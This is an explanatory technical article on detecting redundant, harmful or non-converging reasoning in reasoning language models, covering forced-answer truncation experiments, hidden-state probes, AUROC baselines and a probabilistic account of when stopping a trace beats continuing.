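# Detecting redundant or unproductive reasoning in language models from internal activations

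## Reasoning traces, hidden states and the kinds of wasted reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace, often continues after the answer has settled, and sometimes it never reaches an answer. Every token (a word or piece of a word) takes computing time, and continuing can lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Researchers therefore want to detect reasoning that no longer contributes anything. One approach is to examine the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token, rather than the text alone.

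Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) give a simple example of redundant reasoning in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with published weights, to add 2 and 3. In its first 158 tokens, the model describes two apples and three more, counts to five and adds "That seems correct." It then writes "Wait, maybe I should use my fingers to double-check," and gets five again by counting on fingers, using a number line, reversing the sum to 3 plus 2, and combining two oranges with three bananas. The response ends after 936 tokens with the same answer.

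Anyone who has the finished text and knows the answer can tell that the last 778 tokens, 83% of the total, were unnecessary. A program monitoring the model at token 158 has neither the answer nor the later tokens. It can use the text so far, though a "wait" there might begin either a real correction or an empty one. If it has access to the model's internals, it can also use the activations at that point.

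### How a model produces a trace

A language model represents each token in a text as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens through attention and partly by transforming the vector on its own. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the latest token's hidden state by a matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities, samples one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

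Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. It has 28 layers, and each hidden state holds 3,584 numbers. A 936-token trace would produce about 26,000 hidden states, or 94 million numbers, none of which appear in the text.

A reasoning model writes its trace in a thinking block, between a special opening token and a closing one, and then writes the answer for the user. The model scores the closing token at every step, as it does every other token, and the reasoning ends when the model produces it. Software can also force the reasoning to end. Oladri and colleagues did this by setting the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity once a trace had used up its budget. In forced answering, which works in much the same way, an experimenter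 cuts a trace at some point and makes the model answer immediately.

Reading hidden states takes little extra compute because the model has to produce them anyway. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses forward hooks, pieces of code that copy a layer's output as the model runs, to save the states from just before the first thinking token, from several points along the trace and from its last token. Because a hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, a single pass over a finished trace recovers the states the model had at every point while writing it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports that forced answering needs up to *n* + 1 passes for a trace of *n* sentences, while reading the activations needs one. During live generation, a simple detector on one layer of the 7B model adds a few thousand multiplications per token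 to the several billion the model already performs.

All this requires access to the model's hidden states. Anyone can read those of an open-weight model by running it on their own machine, but customers of a hosted, closed model receive only text, which sometimes excludes the reasoning trace. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, includes models whose reasoning is hidden and which return only a short answer. Companies can read the hidden states of their own models, but the published evidence comes almost entirely from open-weight models, many of them small, tested on mathematics and multiple-choice questions whose answers a program can check. It is not yet known whether this evidence carries over to the largest closed models, or to tasks without a single answer, such as drafting a report.

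### Verbose overthinking, harmful overthinking and non-convergence

The literature uses "overthinking" for several different problems. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, uses it for redundant text, falling accuracy and failure to terminate. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) had earlier applied the word to layers, after finding that a model whose prompt contains false examples often classifies better if its prediction is read from a middle layer. In that older sense, later layers make a single prediction worse, whereas in reasoning models the suspected problem is later tokens.

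Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, give formal definitions of two of the three problems. They split a trace into *N* steps at its line breaks and force an answer after every step. Write *a*(*i*) for the answer after the first *i* steps, with *a*(0) for the answer without any reasoning, and *y* for the correct answer. Let τ be the smallest *i* for which *a*(*i*) = *y*. Every step after τ counts as overthinking, and the end of the trace decides which sort:

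- verbose overthinking: *a*(τ) = *y* and *a*(*N*) = *y*
- harmful overthinking: *a*(τ) = *y* and *a*(*N*) ≠ *y*

If no step yields the correct answer, τ is infinite and neither label applies. The rate of harmful overthinking is the share of all problems where the trace reaches the correct answer at some step but ends on a wrong one.

The definitions depend on only two moments in a trace. If the forced answers run 4, 5, 6, 5 and the correct one is 5, the trace counts as verbose and its last step counts as waste, even though that step repaired an error. Lucky guesses can also affect τ. On a question with four options and ten cut points, a model that guessed blindly and independently each time would choose the right letter at least once in 94% of traces, and many of those traces would be misclassified as harmful overthinking. Caldarella and colleagues find more harmful overthinking on free-form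 questions, where lucky guesses are rare, than on multiple-choice ones, which partly answers this objection.

A harmful label also describes only one run of the model, and another run from the same point may end differently. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) reran a small model from 12 points where it held a correct answer that its trace later lost. The new runs kept the correct answer 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% from the other points tested, so losing the answer was more likely from those 12 points but not inevitable. Published rates of harmful overthinking range from about 2% to a third, depending on the models, problems and measurement method.

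Non-convergence is a different failure, in which the trace reaches the token limit before the model produces the end marker, often because the text has fallen into a loop. Oladri and colleagues gave their 7B model 200 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model ended its reasoning on 113 problems, and 96.5% of those answers were correct. The other 87 traces reached the limit, and only 11.5% of them yielded a correct answer. Stopping such a trace early saves a great deal of computation and usually loses no correct answer.

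The label depends on the limit, however. When Zhou and colleagues raised theirs from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the share of traces that hit it fell from 44% to 11%, so most of the traces cut off at the lower limit just needed more tokens to finish. Oladri and colleagues also ran their 200 problems a second time with the same settings, and the share of traces that ended on their own rose from 56.5% to 62%, so some traces are evidently close to the boundary between finishing and not finishing. They attribute the change to sampling variability. But they used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the likelier cause is small numerical differences between runs.

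### Where the waste begins

The amount of waste in the 2 + 3 trace depends on how waste is defined. The simplest rule counts everything after the first correct answer in the text, so the waste starts at token 158. Chen and colleagues use this rule for one of their measures. *DyCon* (2026) uses a second language model to find the step where the correct answer first appears, and counts the later steps as "potentially redundant".

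Forced answering moves the line to the start of the trace, because DeepSeek-R1 can surely add 2 and 3 without reasoning. This makes τ zero and all 936 tokens superfluous. The method in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) samples several answers at each cut and picks the shortest prefix with the highest share of correct ones, so it would also put the line at the start. It then measures excess length and lost accuracy separately, which distinguishes the verbose component from the harmful one.

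A stricter rule is to look for the point where the answer becomes stable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes an answer that is available now from one that stays correct at every later point of measurement. In the 2 + 3 trace, both occur at the same point because the answer doesn't change afterwards. If the finger count had given six and the number line had then given five again, the first correct answer would still come at token 158, but the stable one would come only at token 289. Scalena and colleagues also look for stability, but they compare each forced answer with the model's own final answer, whether or not it is correct. They also discard traces in which the model answers correctly without reasoning, so they would exclude the 2 + 3 trace.

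The hardest rule to apply is based on whether a token has any further use. Chen and colleagues try a version in which a repeated solution still counts as useful if it introduces a new strategy. They apply it to QwQ-32B-Preview's response to the same sum, which contains 13 solutions in 901 tokens. Under the first-correct-answer rule, 4.3% of those tokens were useful, compared with 35.8% under the new-strategy rule.

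A check that confirms the answer can still be useful. Checking 2 + 3 is unnecessary, but checking a long calculation is reasonable when the result of the check isn't yet known. When Chen and colleagues trained QwQ-32B-Preview to stop at its first correct solution, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 93.0% to 91.0%. Training that kept one further confirming solution gave 92.8%, still with 45% fewer tokens than the original model. The two-point drop amounts to only ten problems, so the evidence is weak, but it is in the expected direction. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) marks the first sentence with a verified correct answer "without assuming that every subsequent token is redundant". A detector trained on any of these labels learns to predict that label, so its score is hard to interpret without knowing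 which label was used.

### Probes, AUROC and what a detector has to beat

The usual detector is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's hidden states without changing the model. The simplest sort is a linear probe, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives its standard form as *p* = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*). Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and the sigmoid function converts any number to one between 0 and 1. For example, a hidden state of only three numbers might be (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), with weights (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and *b* = −1. The weighted sum is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 = 1.5, adding *b* leaves 0.5, and the sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62. If the probe's target is redundancy, this means an estimated 62% chance that the step is redundant. Training finds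 the *w* and *b* that best fit a set of labelled examples.

AUROC measures how well such scores separate positive cases from negative ones. It is the probability that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose three redundant steps score 0.90, 0.62 and 0.40, and two productive steps score 0.70 and 0.30. The redundant step scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of one redundant and one productive step, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not show where to set the cutoff for stopping a model, or how many productive traces a given cutoff would interrupt.

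A good AUROC can also come from trivial cues such as position and wording. Redundant steps come late almost by definition, so a rule that ignores the model and flags the last two thirds of every trace will do rather well. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), where the task is to label the operation that each passage performs, position in the trace is informative on its own, although hidden states predict every operation better in all three models. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes simple text patterns of unproductive self-reflection that are more frequent in incorrect traces than in correct ones of similar length, and anyone who can see the trace can count them without access to the model's activations.

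Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, show how much of a probe's success such baselines can explain. Their probe, a small neural network on the hidden states of two Qwen3 models, predicts whether the final answer is correct with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that uses only eleven features of the text, such as the frequency of checking and backtracking sentences, reaches 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger. The probe's lead is real but smaller than the 0.05 the team had set in advance as the minimum sign that a probe uses information in the hidden states. When the task was to find the step at which a trace becomes unrecoverable, no single probe did better than a rule that uses the trace's length to guess a late step.

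The hidden states of one trace resemble each other, so a probe trained on half of a trace may recognise the problem when tested on the other half. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* avoids this by splitting the data by question, so that no trace appears in both the training and test sets.

Oladri and colleagues compared their probe for non-convergence with seven surface features, including repetition and the model's uncertainty about the next token. Between 50 and 300 tokens into a trace, the features had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 and the hidden states 0.56 to 0.62, with an average lead of 0.035 (*p* = 0.063). The probe's 3,584 weights were fitted on only 200 traces. The team also replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus itself, which raises even a detector with no predictive power above 0.5 on average, so a score near 0.6 is weaker evidence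 than it looks.

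## Truncation experiments: when the answer settles and what the rest costs

Most labels used to train detectors come from forced answering, which means cutting a reasoning trace short and making the model answer immediately. Doing this after every sentence of a finished trace shows how the answer develops. The first cut after which the answer no longer changes is the earliest point where the model could have stopped with the same result.

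*Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Marilyn's record sold ten times as many copies as Harald's, and together they sold 88,000. The question is how many Harald sold. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gives a forced answer of 1,000 at the first cut, 8,800 at the second and 8,000 at the third. The trace then continues with "Wait, let me double-check that" and multiplies 8,000 by 11, but the four remaining forced answers are all still 8,000.

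Scalena and colleagues describe the procedure in most detail. They split a trace into *n* sentences at sentence-ending punctuation. For each *i* from 0 to *n*, they join the question, the opening marker, the first *i* sentences, the closing marker and the words "Therefore, the final answer is", followed by the start of a box for the answer. The model continues this text with its most probable tokens, up to 64, which is enough for an answer but leaves little room for more reasoning. A program then checks whether the answer is equivalent to the one the model gives after the full trace, counting 3/2 and 1.5 as the same.

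Liu and Wang use these comparisons to label every sentence 1 from the point where the answer stops changing, and every earlier sentence 0. Scalena and colleagues use them to label a sentence "no-guess" if the model's confidence at that point is low, "mid-guess" if the model is confident of an answer other than its final one, and "final-guess" if it is confident of its final answer. The threshold between low and high confidence is halfway between the model's confidence without any reasoning and its confidence after the full trace.

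Such labels describe what a model answers when someone interrupts it. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the added words push the model towards an answer it might otherwise have kept revising. Taking only the most probable answer also hides smaller shifts. If a sentence raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 45% and lowers the probability of a wrong answer from 90% to 55%, the forced answer stays the same and the sentence looks useless.

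### The commitment boundary

To find the sentence that matters most, Scalena and colleagues use the model's confidence *p*(*i*), a probability that they read from the first token of the forced answer after *i* sentences. The contribution of sentence *i* is the rise it brings:

Δ(*i*) = *p*(*i*) − *p*(*i* − 1)

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest Δ. If the confidence values are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90, the rises are 0.03, 0.02, 0.75, 0.03 and 0.02, so the boundary is the third sentence.

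Real traces often resemble this example. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the largest rise in confidence was a median of 4.6 times the second largest across 3,119 traces. Most confidence values were close to either the starting level or the final one, so the model tends to settle on its answer within a single sentence.

The paper gives two inconsistent definitions of *p*. The main text uses the model's confidence in whichever answer it favours at that point, while an appendix uses the probability of the final answer's first token. Under the first definition, a sudden jump in confidence in a wrong guess could count as the boundary even if the model later dropped that guess. This can't happen often, because nearly all forced answers after the boundary match the final one.

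Scalena and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B from Alibaba and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it from Google. The problems came from MATH-500, AIME 2025, ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). Depending on the dataset, the boundary fell after 13–23% of the trace in gemma and after 43–68% in gpt-oss, so the choice of model made more difference than the choice of task. In the most extreme case, 87% of gemma's reasoning came after its answer had settled.

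These percentages describe a selected set of traces. The set excludes traces in which the model was right without any reasoning, which are the most wasteful cases. Scalena and colleagues also dropped traces that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This second filter removes traces that wander without settling, and it ensures that confidence rises substantially over every remaining trace, though not necessarily in one sentence. The remaining traces therefore contain few examples of the failures that a detector trained on them might later have to recognise.

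Scalena and colleagues also discarded traces in which different answers began with the same token. If a model splits numbers into digits, for example, 49 and 420 both begin with the token 4, so a high probability for that token could belong to either. This filter removed about 9% of all traces, but 57% of gemma's traces on AIME 2025, which would leave only 39 of 90. For gemma and Qwen3, they left out traces that exceeded the available memory, presumably the longest ones.

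Before the boundary, the forced answers seem to reflect real progress. On MATH-500, gpt-oss traces that contained a mid-guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. The same mid-guesses also recurred when the model solved a problem again, with a median overlap of 0.71 between the sets of guesses in two traces (1 means identical sets). Random noise from the interruption wouldn't recur like this, although a fixed bias towards certain guesses could.

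### What happens when the numbers are wrong

Cutting off the end of a trace shows that the model can reach its answer without that text, but the model may still use the text when it is there. Scalena and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss on AIME 2025 by raising or lowering a share of the numbers in a trace by 1 to 5 each and then forcing an answer. With 20% of the numbers changed, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after it. With 50% changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

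The intact trace gives the original answer by definition, so a survival rate of 72% means that corrupting half the numbers after the boundary changed the answer in 28% of runs. This doesn't support their conclusion that the steps after the boundary have "little to no influence" on the answer. The model may just be copying, since the last sentences of a trace usually restate the result. If 70 has been changed to 73 there, the model may repeat 73. But in that case the later text still affects the answer.

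The two conditions differ in how much of the reasoning the team kept, as well as in the position of the errors. When the team changed the text before the boundary, they removed everything after it, including any later check that might have repaired the damage. When they changed the text after the boundary, they kept all the correct work before it. This probably widens the gap between the two results. A better test would corrupt the first part and keep the rest, which would also show whether the rechecking ever repairs a mistake.

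### How much of a trace comes after the answer

Liu and Wang measure the share of sentences a model needs before its forced answer stops changing for good. Their abstract gives 60% for mathematics, but in their plot for the 32B model the most common values are about 80% for GSM8K and MATH-500 and about 90% for AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond. For Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the most common value is near zero. By this measure, 10–20% of a typical mathematics trace is surplus, much less than Scalena and colleagues found for gemma or gpt-oss.

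The studies use different models and different rules for locating the settling point. Under Liu and Wang's rule, one stray forced answer near the end of a trace moves the settling point there, even if the answer had been stable for hundreds of sentences. A rule based on the largest rise in confidence is less sensitive to such an answer.

A third measure, the Ratio of the First Correct Step (RFCS), divides the position of the first step with the correct answer by the length of the trace. It comes from the ByteDance paper *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026). A value of 1 means that the model stops as soon as it has the answer. In all three models tested on MATH-500, more than half of the correctly solved problems had a value below 1. In one example, the correct answer appeared after 500 tokens and another 452 tokens of checking followed, which gives a value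 of about 0.53. This share measures how common surplus steps are, but not how long they run, since one extra step is enough to bring the value below 1.

The largest set of measurements is in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. It covers 92,448 traces by six open-weight models on 963 questions, with a cut about every 256 tokens and 16 sampled answers at each cut. Write *P*(*k*) for the share of correct answers at cut *k*, *L*(*k*) for the number of thinking tokens up to it, and *n* for the end of the trace. If *m* is the earliest cut with the highest *P*, the two measures are:

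- overthinking ratio = 1 − *L*(*m*) / *L*(*n*)
- accuracy degradation = *P*(*m*) − *P*(*n*)

On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after the best cut, and continuing to the end cost 9.0 percentage points of accuracy. The averages differ a good deal between question sets:

| Question set | Mean thinking tokens | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 3,678 | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
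| AIME 2024–2026 | 13,121 | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10,659 | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 5,668 | 61.4% | 17.0 points |

MATH500 thus has the most surplus text but the smallest loss of accuracy. Length and harm need separate measurements, and a detector that is good at finding one may be poor at the other.

Both measures run too high because they use the highest of many noisy values, which is usually high partly by chance. Suppose a model has a steady 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 20 cuts, so the reasoning makes no difference. With 16 answers per cut, the highest share would still average about 73%, and the formula would give a loss of 23 points. In the study's own check, using 4 answers per cut instead of 16 raises the overthinking ratio from 64.3% to 74.7% and the degradation from 9.0 to 11.1 points. Both were still falling as the number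 of answers reached 16, so the true values are probably lower. The error should be largest where a model's answers vary among a few options, as on GPQA-Diamond, which has the largest reported loss.

The best stopping point also varies from run to run. Between two traces by the same model on the same question, the overthinking ratio differed by 20 points on average. With hindsight and the correct answers, choosing the best cut for each trace would match the accuracy of full reasoning using 14.2% of the tokens, while choosing one budget per question would need 35.0%. No real method has this information, and both figures are too low because choosing with hindsight also favors stopping points that did well by chance. Still, the gap between them is the main argument for a detector that works on individual traces.

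Generating fewer tokens should also shorten the wait, but timings are much harder to find than token counts. The Decoder reports that inference time fell by more than 40% across most models and benchmarks after the ByteDance team retrained models to stop earlier. For Qwen3-8B, the average response shrank from 18,342 to 9,183 tokens without a loss of accuracy. These savings came from retraining the models, not from using a detector to stop unchanged ones.

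### Correct answers that later reasoning loses

In harmful overthinking, a model reaches a correct answer but loses it as it keeps reasoning. Caldarella and colleagues report that this happened on 22.1% of GPQA questions for Qwen3 and 20.3% for Intern-S1, another open-weight model. On AIME 2025, it happened on 33.3% of questions for both models, and stopping at the first correct step would have raised Qwen3's accuracy from 58.3% to 91.7%.

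The AIME rates may be based on very few problems. The exam set has 30, so an accuracy of 58.3% would mean 17.5 correct answers, which is impossible in one run over the full set. The figure would fit 7 correct answers out of 12.

For models that also process images, the rate of harmful traces ranged from about 4% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, to 23% on MathVision's mathematics problems. The rate was 24% for free-form questions and 11% for multiple-choice questions. Caldarella and colleagues used another language model to compare the last correct point in each harmful trace with the end of the trace, and found that the main causes of error were misread images and faulty logic. Calculation errors were not the most common kind for any combination of model and benchmark.

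They also plot the chance that an answer is still correct some number of steps after it first was. It drops to about 20% after 100 further steps. Only long traces have that many further steps, and models write long traces mostly on problems they find hard, so the drop doesn't mean that 100 more steps would turn four out of five correct answers wrong.

Stopping early showed no sign of saving correct answers when Caldarella and colleagues ended the reasoning once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps. The average trace shrank from 17.2 to 8.9 steps, and accuracy fell slightly, from 66.5% to 64.3%. The harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, but stopping early may not be the cause. Accuracy and the harmful rate add up to the share of traces that are correct at some step, and cutting traces short can't increase that share. Yet it rose from 76.6% to 82.7%, so the two sets of figures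 must describe different traces.

Concern about harm began earlier for agents, models that act in an environment over many steps. The Decoder mentions a study from about 2025 in which excessive thinking noticeably hurt performance on interactive tasks. The models from that period are now outdated, and truncation experiments have not settled whether excessive thinking also hurts newer ones. An agent in the middle of a task often has no single final answer that truncation could force it to give, and Scalena and colleagues note that a commitment boundary may not exist in such cases.

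### A fixed budget and the traces that never finish

Oladri and colleagues limited the thinking of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B during generation instead of cutting finished traces. They tried budgets of 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and compared them with runs that could use up to 10,000. For each benchmark, they found the smallest budget such that it and every larger budget kept at least 95% of the unrestricted accuracy. This was 256 tokens, the smallest budget they tried, on both GSM8K and MATH-500. They infer that the answer is effectively fixed within the first 256 tokens of thinking.

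No budget met this condition on AIME, where most runs that finished were correct and most that reached the limit were not. Difficulty explains part of this split. Among the hardest third of the problems, all 18 finished runs were correct and all 41 unfinished ones were wrong. But a problem's position in the exam, a rough guide to its difficulty, accounts for less than 19% of the variation in whether a run finishes.

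Oladri and colleagues estimate that a perfect early detector could save 43.5% of the computation on AIME, the same as the share of runs that never finish. This estimate is too low because it treats all runs as equally long. The 87 unfinished runs used 10,000 tokens each, or 870,000 in total, while the 113 finished runs averaged about 4,100, or about 463,000 in total. The unfinished runs therefore used about 65% of all tokens, and stopping them at the start would save nearly all of that. When the team repeated the experiment on the same problems, the share was 56%, because fewer runs hit the token limit and the finished ones were longer.

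Abandoning all 87 unfinished runs would lower accuracy from 59.5% to 54.5%, because ten of them did give a correct answer. A system that forced an answer before stopping might recover some of those ten.

It is uncertain how many of the unfinished runs would never have finished. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* allowed the same 7B model up to 32,768 thinking tokens, and its AIME traces averaged 12,902. That average is above Oladri and colleagues' limit, which suggests that some of their unfinished runs only needed more tokens, although the exams in the Pareto study were more recent and perhaps harder. DeepSeek also advises against greedy decoding for these models because it encourages repetition, so ordinary sampling might produce fewer endless traces.

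### Reasoning that continues after a forced end

All of these experiments assume that the model stops reasoning when the thinking block closes. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that it may not. They used two existing methods to decide when to stop a model, one based on its confidence in a trial answer and the other on whether its trial answers agree. At the chosen point they inserted the closing marker and let the model continue. Sometimes the model kept reasoning where the answer should have been, and later produced a second closing marker.

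How often a second marker appeared depended strongly on the model. Averaged over five benchmarks, the rate was 16% or 28% for the 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, depending on the stopping method, and 34% or 23% for QwQ-32B. It was below 3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model and Qwen3-14B. A second marker never appeared after one that a model had produced on its own.

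Deeper cuts made a second marker more likely. It was rare when the 14B distilled model lost less than a fifth of its MATH-500 trace, but the rate rose to about 40% when the model lost more than nine tenths. The text before the second marker also reads like ordinary reasoning. It usually contains "Wait", which hardly ever occurs after that marker, and it tends to be longer when more of the trace was cut (a correlation of 0.67 over 168 cases).

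This continuation helps the model get the answer right. Koh and colleagues suppressed much of it by increasing the model's attention to the inserted marker. In the 99 MATH-500 cases where the 14B model had continued reasoning, accuracy then fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. Some of the reasoning removed by the cut was evidently still needed, and the model had been doing it in the answer instead.

It also changes how many tokens are saved. With the confidence-based method, QwQ-32B's thinking fell from 4,868 tokens to 2,707, an apparent 44% saving. But its answers grew from 636 tokens to 2,282, so the total fell by only 9%. Counting only thinking tokens can therefore greatly overstate the savings. The overthinking ratio could mislead in the same way, because it excludes the answer, which could run to 4,096 tokens at each cut. This problem is much less likely to affect Scalena and colleagues' boundary,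 because their model had to begin its final answer immediately and had at most 64 tokens for it.

On GSM8K, 256 thinking tokens may have seemed to be enough because the model seldom reached that limit. Liu and Wang found that the same 7B model generated only 181 tokens per problem on average.

MATH-500 is different because the 7B model's traces there average 3,652 tokens, and a 256-token limit removes about 93% of that. Oladri and colleagues forced only the closing marker. The model could then keep writing until it reached 10,000 tokens in total, which left ample room to move its reasoning into the answer. They do not report how long its answers were.

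Koh and colleagues did not test the 7B model, and its 1.5B relative rarely produced a second marker. But counting second markers misses some of the effect. When the researchers skipped the thinking block, the 1.5B model's answers averaged 2,138 tokens, compared with 769 after a full trace, yet only 3.4% contained a second marker. Qwen3-14B's answers grew from 822 to 2,903 tokens with no second markers. A similar shift is likely in the 7B model, though nobody has measured it under the 256-token limit.

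The threshold was also unusually easy to reach. Oladri and colleagues report an unrestricted accuracy of 62.5% on MATH-500, while other teams get 91% to 93% from the same model. Their 95% criterion therefore required only 59.4%. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, the model scored 81.6% with an empty thinking block, though it again had room to work in the answer. If decoding problems or a grading program that missed correct answers caused some of the errors Oladri and colleagues counted, the same faults could have lowered the score at every budget and made extra thinking look useless. Oladri and colleagues also used only 200 problems, and their 95% confidence interval for the sufficient budget on MATH-500 covers the whole range they tested, from 256 to 4,096 tokens.

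The MATH-500 result is therefore poor evidence that the answer settles within 256 tokens. Repeating the sweep with a 64-token limit on the answer would show how much of the accuracy depends on reasoning the model does after the forced end.

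## Theory: when stopping beats continuing

Forced answering measures how good a model's answer is at the point of interruption. Deciding whether to interrupt also requires an estimate of how good the answer would be if the model reasoned to the end. Zhou and colleagues express both as probabilities. The current-answer accuracy, which they call the "commitment", is the model's chance of being right if it has to answer immediately. The final-answer forecast, which they call the "verdict", is its chance of being right if it reasons to the end. Stopping now is more accurate than continuing to the end whenever the current-answer accuracy exceeds the final-answer forecast.

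Suppose reasoning traces A and B each have a 50% chance of reaching the correct answer if the model continues. If the model stopped now, it would be right 75% of the time on A and 25% of the time on B, so stopping would improve accuracy on A and reduce it on B. A detector that predicts final correctness gives both traces the same score, so no cutoff on that score can stop A and let B continue.

Watching the forecast over time doesn't help either. Suppose current-answer accuracy starts at 50% in both traces, then rises to 75% in one and falls to 25% in the other at the second step, and both traces end at the third. If nothing before the end reveals the outcome, the forecast is 50% for both traces at each of the first two steps.

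### Why an exact forecast has no predictable drift

An exact forecast of the chance that a trace ends correct can't decline predictably, even when further reasoning does harm. Suppose the forecast is now 60%, and the next paragraph will move it to either 80% or 40%. These two outcomes must be equally likely. If 80% were more likely, the average would be above 60%, so the chance of ending correct would already be above 60%.

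In symbols, let *Y* be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let *F*(*t*) be everything the model has generated up to step *t*. The forecast is Φ(*t*) = E[*Y* | *F*(*t*)], the expected value of *Y* given the trace so far. Then

E[Φ(*t* + 1) | *F*(*t*)] = E[ E[*Y* | *F*(*t* + 1)] | *F*(*t*) ] = E[*Y* | *F*(*t*)] = Φ(*t*)

The middle step uses the tower property of conditional expectation, under which the average of a later, better-informed forecast over everything that might happen equals the current forecast. This property makes the forecast a martingale. It can still fall sharply in a particular trace, but the fall could not have been predicted from the trace so far. This holds whether further reasoning helps or hurts, because the forecast already includes its expected effect. A stable forecast is therefore not evidence that continuing is harmless.

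The result applies to an exact forecast that uses the whole trace so far, whereas a probe usually reads only the latest hidden state. Suppose an early state contains a clue that is right 80% of the time, and the next state no longer contains it. The best forecast from the state alone then falls from 80% to 50%, although the trace's chance of success hasn't changed. So a predictable fall in a probe's score could simply mean that the state has lost information.

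Zhou and colleagues tried to confirm the theory with probes on the hidden states of two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They expected the movements of the final-answer probe to be less predictable than those of the current-answer probe. When they refitted the probes ten times per model, this happened in four refits for the 1.5B model and one for the 7B model. They could not tell whether the hidden states lacked information or the probes were poor estimators. The theorem holds for exact forecasts, but its use with real probes is unconfirmed.

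### The change still to come

Write π(*t*) for the current-answer accuracy at step *t*. Its drift *b*(*t*) is the change expected over the next step:

*b*(*t*) = E[π(*t* + 1) − π(*t*) | *F*(*t*)]

Positive drift means that the next step should improve the current answer, and negative drift means that it should make it worse. When the trace ends, at step τ, the current answer is the final answer, so π(τ) = *Y*. The final outcome therefore equals the present accuracy plus all the later changes:

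*Y* = π(*t*) + [π(*t* + 1) − π(*t*)] + … + [π(τ) − π(τ − 1)]

Taking the expected value of both sides, given the trace so far, turns *Y* into Φ(*t*) and each change into its expected drift. Rearranging gives

π(*t*) − Φ(*t*) = −E[*b*(*t*) + *b*(*t* + 1) + … + *b*(τ − 1) | *F*(*t*)]

For example, suppose the current-answer accuracy is 90% and the three remaining steps have expected changes of +2, −5 and −7 points. The forecast is 80%, so stopping now gains 10 points over running to the end. Only the total matters for this comparison, so if a step with an expected loss of 5 points comes before one with an expected gain of 8, the model should continue.

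### Token costs and the option of stopping later

Tokens also cost money and time. If each token has a price λ, measured in accuracy, and the model is expected to write *K* more tokens, the value of running to the end is

Φ(*t*) − π(*t*) − λ*K*

Suppose the forecast is 92%, the current-answer accuracy is 90% and the trace has 3,000 tokens to go. With no penalty on tokens, continuing gains 2 points. With a penalty of one point per 1,000 tokens (λ = 0.00001), the penalty for the remaining tokens is 3 points, so the model should stop even though continuing would improve accuracy. With half that penalty, continuing has a net gain of half a point.

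No single penalty for further reasoning suits every user. *Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar et al., 2025) gives the example of a system that has to decide whether a fruit is edible. Someone who wants to eat the fruit needs the answer before it spoils, but a botanist compiling an encyclopedia can wait.

The formula compares only two options, stopping now and running to the end. Suppose the current-answer accuracy is 50%, the next paragraph will raise it to 90%, and the rest of the trace will bring it down to 40%. The forecast is then 40%, which favors stopping now, but the best choice is to write one more paragraph and then stop. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, include this option by defining the value of a point in the trace recursively:

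*V*(*i*) = max{ π(*i*), E[*V*(*i* + 1)] − λ × (expected tokens in the next step) }

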